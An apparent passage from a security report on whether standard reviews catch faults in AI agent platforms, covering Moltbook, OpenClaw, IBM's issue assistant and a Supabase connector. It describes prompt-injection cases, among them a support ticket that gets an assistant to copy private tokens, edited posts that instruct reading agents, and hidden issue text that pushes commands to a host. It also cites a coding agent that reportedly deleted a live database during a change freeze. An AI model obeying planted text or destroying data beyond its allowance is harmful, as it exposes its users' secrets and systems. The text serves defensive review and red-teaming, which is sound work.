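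MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes attack techniques and real cases, including several on OpenClaw. A reviewer can use it to choose attacks and to describe findings in terms others recognise. ATLAS does not set a standard that a platform must meet.

None of these documents binds a private company by itself, although a contract could require a supplier to follow one. Pillsbury, a law firm, suggests that NIST's agent initiative may eventually influence procurement requirements. US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to their own systems. NIST plans supplements to that catalogue for AI, but in August 2026 it still listed those for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed.

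### The cases and their controls

The table compares faults from the reviews and thefts with the controls that security teams already use. "Covered" means that the operator had some protection and a standard review would have found the defect in that protection. "Covered but not applied" means that the operator had left out or switched off a well-known control. "Not covered" means that a standard review could have passed the system despite the fault.

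| Case | Fault | Existing control | Would a standard review test it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Strangers could read agents' keys | Row-level rules | Yes, with a visitor's requests | Covered but not applied |
| Mass scans | AI-built apps left tables open | Row-level rules, or no grant | Yes, if the owner orders a review | Covered but not applied |
| OpenClaw gateways | A proxy made strangers look like the owner | A login for every connection | Yes, if the tester goes through a proxy | Covered |
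| IBM's tests | The agent's commands reached the host and other repositories | Isolated containers, accounts with few rights | Yes | Covered but not applied |
| SRLabs' review | Debug mode was on and the password was weak | Release checks, a second sign-in factor | Yes | Covered but not applied |
| Comet's Opik | A changed address probably received a saved key | Limits on where the server may send keys | Yes, with an ordinary account | Covered |
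| METR's server | A failed login let a stranger ask an agent for its key | A login that blocks access when it fails | Yes | Covered but not applied |
| SupaPwn | One customer could reach other databases | Tenant isolation, narrow credentials | Yes, if the tester may combine faults | Covered |
| Supabase connector | A ticket misled an authorised agent | A narrow database role limits the damage | No, because each role behaves correctly | Not covered |
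| Moltbook | An edited post could instruct other agents | Row-level rules stop the edit | The edit, but not its effect on readers | Covered but not applied for the edit, not covered for the effect |
| IBM's tests | Monitoring trusted the agent's actions | Logging, separate accounts | Whether logs exist, but not why the agent acted | Not covered |

Eight of the eleven rows support the view that known practice would have been enough. Most of the reviewers had no special access and tended to find faults visible from outside, so this count doesn't measure how common each kind of fault is.

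### An authorised agent misled by stored text

In the Supabase demonstration, a support ticket led a developer's assistant to copy private tokens into a reply. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy because someone has tricked it into using its own permissions on their behalf. They knew about this problem long before language models, and the usual fix is for the program to check who is asking and apply that person's permissions. A web server can do this because each request arrives with the caller's token.

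That check would have passed here, because the developer had asked for the tickets and could read the token table. But the instruction to fetch the tokens came from the ticket, and a model cannot reliably track who wrote each sentence.

According to Biometric Update, NIST's principles address confused deputies by combining delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic decisions. In the ticket example, these measures would together keep the tokens safe. The assistant would hold only the rights the developer delegated for the task, and least privilege would limit those rights to the ticket tables. The rule would sit outside the model, and the database would refuse the same query every time, regardless of the ticket's contents.

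But narrow permissions don't help when the harmful step is part of the agent's job. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an attacker gets an agent to treat valid records as "old". The agent uses its permitted tools to delete the records and then email the affected data out.

An attacker may be able to mislead an agent without writing an instruction. When the text of a GitHub issue contradicted the code, IBM's issue assistant often relied on the issue, so a false error report could change its proposed fix. Kim and colleagues list such false data as a separate attack from planted instructions. A filter that searches for commands would miss a made-up error message, so a reviewer has to test for both attacks.

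A red-team test could cover the ticket attack. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends that testers define starting prompts for each OWASP risk, ways to vary them and a clear criterion for failure. A reviewer could put a fake token in a private table in a test copy, file a ticket that asks for it, and then rephrase, translate or disguise the request in further tickets. Any query on the private table would count as a failure, even if the reply never reached the customer.

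Attackers may get more attempts than a reviewer. IBM's assistant was open to the public and posted detailed comments even when an attack failed, so an attacker could practise on a private repository before attacking a valuable one.

### Write access as a way to instruct other agents

Any standard review would report that a stranger could edit Moltbook's posts. It might not rate the flaw as serious, because reviewers usually judge a flaw like this by the value of the data that can be changed, and a forum post has little value. When agents read the data, the severity also depends on what those agents can do, such as send email from their owners' accounts.

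Web testers know a similar fault called stored cross-site scripting, in which a stranger saves text on a site and other visitors' browsers run it as code. Developers prevent it by marking the saved text as text, so browsers don't run it. The nearest equivalent for agents, the warning that Supabase's connector wraps around query results, is less reliable. Reviewers can therefore use what they know about cross-site scripting to decide where to look, but the fix doesn't fully carry over to agents.

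A reviewer can extend an ordinary access test by listing the programs that read each table strangers can write to, along with each program's permissions. On a small platform with tables for agents, messages and posts, the list for "posts" might show that 300 agents read the feed and that 40 of them can send email. Anyone who can change a popular post can try to instruct those 40 agents. The list also helps the reviewer decide which connections between the feed and email access to remove first, for example by having an agent without email access read the feed instead.

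Row-level rules would not have stopped a registered agent from publishing a hostile post. Sotiropoulos recommends that agents sign their messages and check each other's identities. Signatures would have revealed if a stranger had rewritten a post, as long as the signing keys were not in the same open database. But a signed post could still be unsafe to follow, since a hostile agent can sign its own posts.

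### Agent actions that logs attribute to a trusted service

The monitoring that treated the agents as trusted in IBM's tests would probably have passed a standard review, which checks that logs exist and perhaps that someone reads them. A more useful test is to plant an instruction, let the agent act on it, and then ask the security team to work out which agent acted, for whom, and which text caused it.

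Security guidance has long recommended giving each program its own account, which at least lets an operator tell an issue assistant's actions from a billing service's. But many agents borrow a person's credentials instead. Ganesan lists missing attribution as one of four recurring failures in how agents use credentials, because services can't tell an agent's actions from its owner's and nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it.

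In Ganesan's proposed design, the program that signs an agent's requests also writes the log, and the agent cannot write to the log itself. Each entry records the agent, the person whose permission it used, the action and the result, including refusals. Each entry depends on the one before it, so a deletion would leave a visible gap. The log would miss actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, unless the software running the agent reported them.

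Even a complete record of this kind can mislead an investigator. An entry recording that a developer's assistant read the token table would be accurate, but an investigator would probably assume the developer had asked for it. Tracing the action to the ticket also requires the text the model received, and keeping that text creates another store of private conversations, which the operator has to protect and delete on schedule.

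### Whether agent-specific tests find more

*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, treats attacks on the model as a fourth kind of test, alongside reading the code, running the application and conventional penetration testing. It favours covering all four in one run, so that a tester can connect a weak point in the code with a weakness in the model.

The command filter in IBM's issue assistant had an ordinary logic fault that let any command matching the permitted list skip the check against the forbidden list. A code reviewer could have found the fault but might have rated it as minor, assuming that only the company's own agent could send commands. A test with hidden text in an issue showed that anyone able to open an issue could get commands to the host, as long as the repository's owner then asked the assistant to look at it. The agent-specific test added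 little to the list of repairs but made them much more urgent.

SRLabs' takeover of an assistant and the October study of OpenClaw reports both point to ordinary access faults instead. None of these studies directly compared the two kinds of test by running both on the same agents and counting what each missed.

Tests designed for agents have gaps too. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026 and compares them with InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 tests for planted instructions. The tests covered only three of the registry's twelve attack surfaces, the parts of a system where problems can enter. Every test involved an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records describe failures that nobody provoked, including one in which a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes.

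Of those 92 failures, 87 caused real harm, nearly half of all the harmful events in the registry. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading such figures as failure rates, because the registry contains only what people disclosed. It also includes physical autonomous machines, so some of the failures may not involve agent platforms. The gap still matters to a reviewer because penetration tests and injection tests both assume an attacker, so neither would normally check what an agent does with an ambiguous but honest request.

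Evidence on how many firms run agent-specific tests is thinner. Eykholt and colleagues report defences from the two development teams, but these do not include such tests. The issue assistant's team said that a user who tagged an issue for the agent had consented to everything it then did. Two teams are too few to estimate a rate, but both worked under formal review, so less careful companies may well do no better. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon refer to OWASP's work on agents or build it into their products. This shows that large companies know the guidance, but not that they test against it.

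### Objections and replies

An operator could apply every well-known control and still fail the ticket test, which is the main objection to the view that existing practice is enough. Its defenders can reply that the developer's assistant had far too much access, and that giving programs only the rights they need is one of the oldest rules in security. That argument holds for narrow jobs, such as answering one customer's question.

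Limiting an agent's permissions works less well when its job requires wide access or relying on text from strangers. An assistant that fixes bugs has to read reports from the public and write code. A company can confine it to one repository, but any permission that allows a good fix also allows a sabotaged one, so someone still has to review the code.

The view that agents have changed security is supported by less evidence of actual harm. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the risks in the agentic list "are not theoretical", but they name an incident for only six of the ten entries. For the first entry they cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, which Kumar and colleagues classify as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. The attackers whose notes Amazon's decoys captured looked for default passwords and exposed files. A company with a small budget would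 therefore do better to close its open tables and panels first.

Supporters of that view can reply that the lack of recorded thefts is weak evidence, because a theft through an agent looks like the agent's normal work. They can also argue that attackers take the easiest way in and will turn to agents' inputs as operators close easier routes. Both points are plausible, but neither establishes how soon attackers would make that change.

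A company can decide what to test without settling the argument. It can use Willison's three conditions for data theft, and the related check for agents that can destroy data, to identify which agents need a test with planted text, even if an ordinary review has found nothing wrong. For the others, the money is probably better spent on the ordinary review and a few ambiguous requests to see what the agent does when nobody is attacking it.
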